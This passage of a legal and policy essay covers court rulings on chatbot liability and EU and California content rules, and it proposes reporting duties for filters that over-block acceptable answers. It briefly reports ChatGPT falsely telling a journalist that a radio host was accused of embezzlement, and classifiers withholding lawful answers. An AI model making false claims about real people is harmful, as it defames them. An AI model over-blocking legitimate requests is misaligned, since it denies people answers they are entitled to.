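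American courts have not settled the point. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a mother's suit against Character.AI over her son's suicide, declined at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties later settled. Also in May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, where ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host was accused of embezzlement. The court relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings and on the fact that the journalist had not believed the claim. The Munich court gave much less weight to the reader's ability to check the output.

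EU lawmakers concede in the recitals that their ban interferes with freedom of expression, but defend it as narrow. It covers realistic depictions of identifiable people, excludes material made with consent, and requires only reasonable safeguards from general services. This defence is good for sexual images because the definition lists body parts and leaves regulators little room for interpretation. California's phrase "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content" is much looser. A memoir, a prevention leaflet and an encouragement to die can share most of their vocabulary, so the effect on lawful speech depends heavily on how well the classifier tells them apart.

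Lawmakers could address part of the objection by requiring services to report over-blocking. The Digital Services Act already requires many online services to report the accuracy and possible error rate of the software that moderates users' content. A similar duty for chat services would have to cover acceptable answers that the filter withheld.
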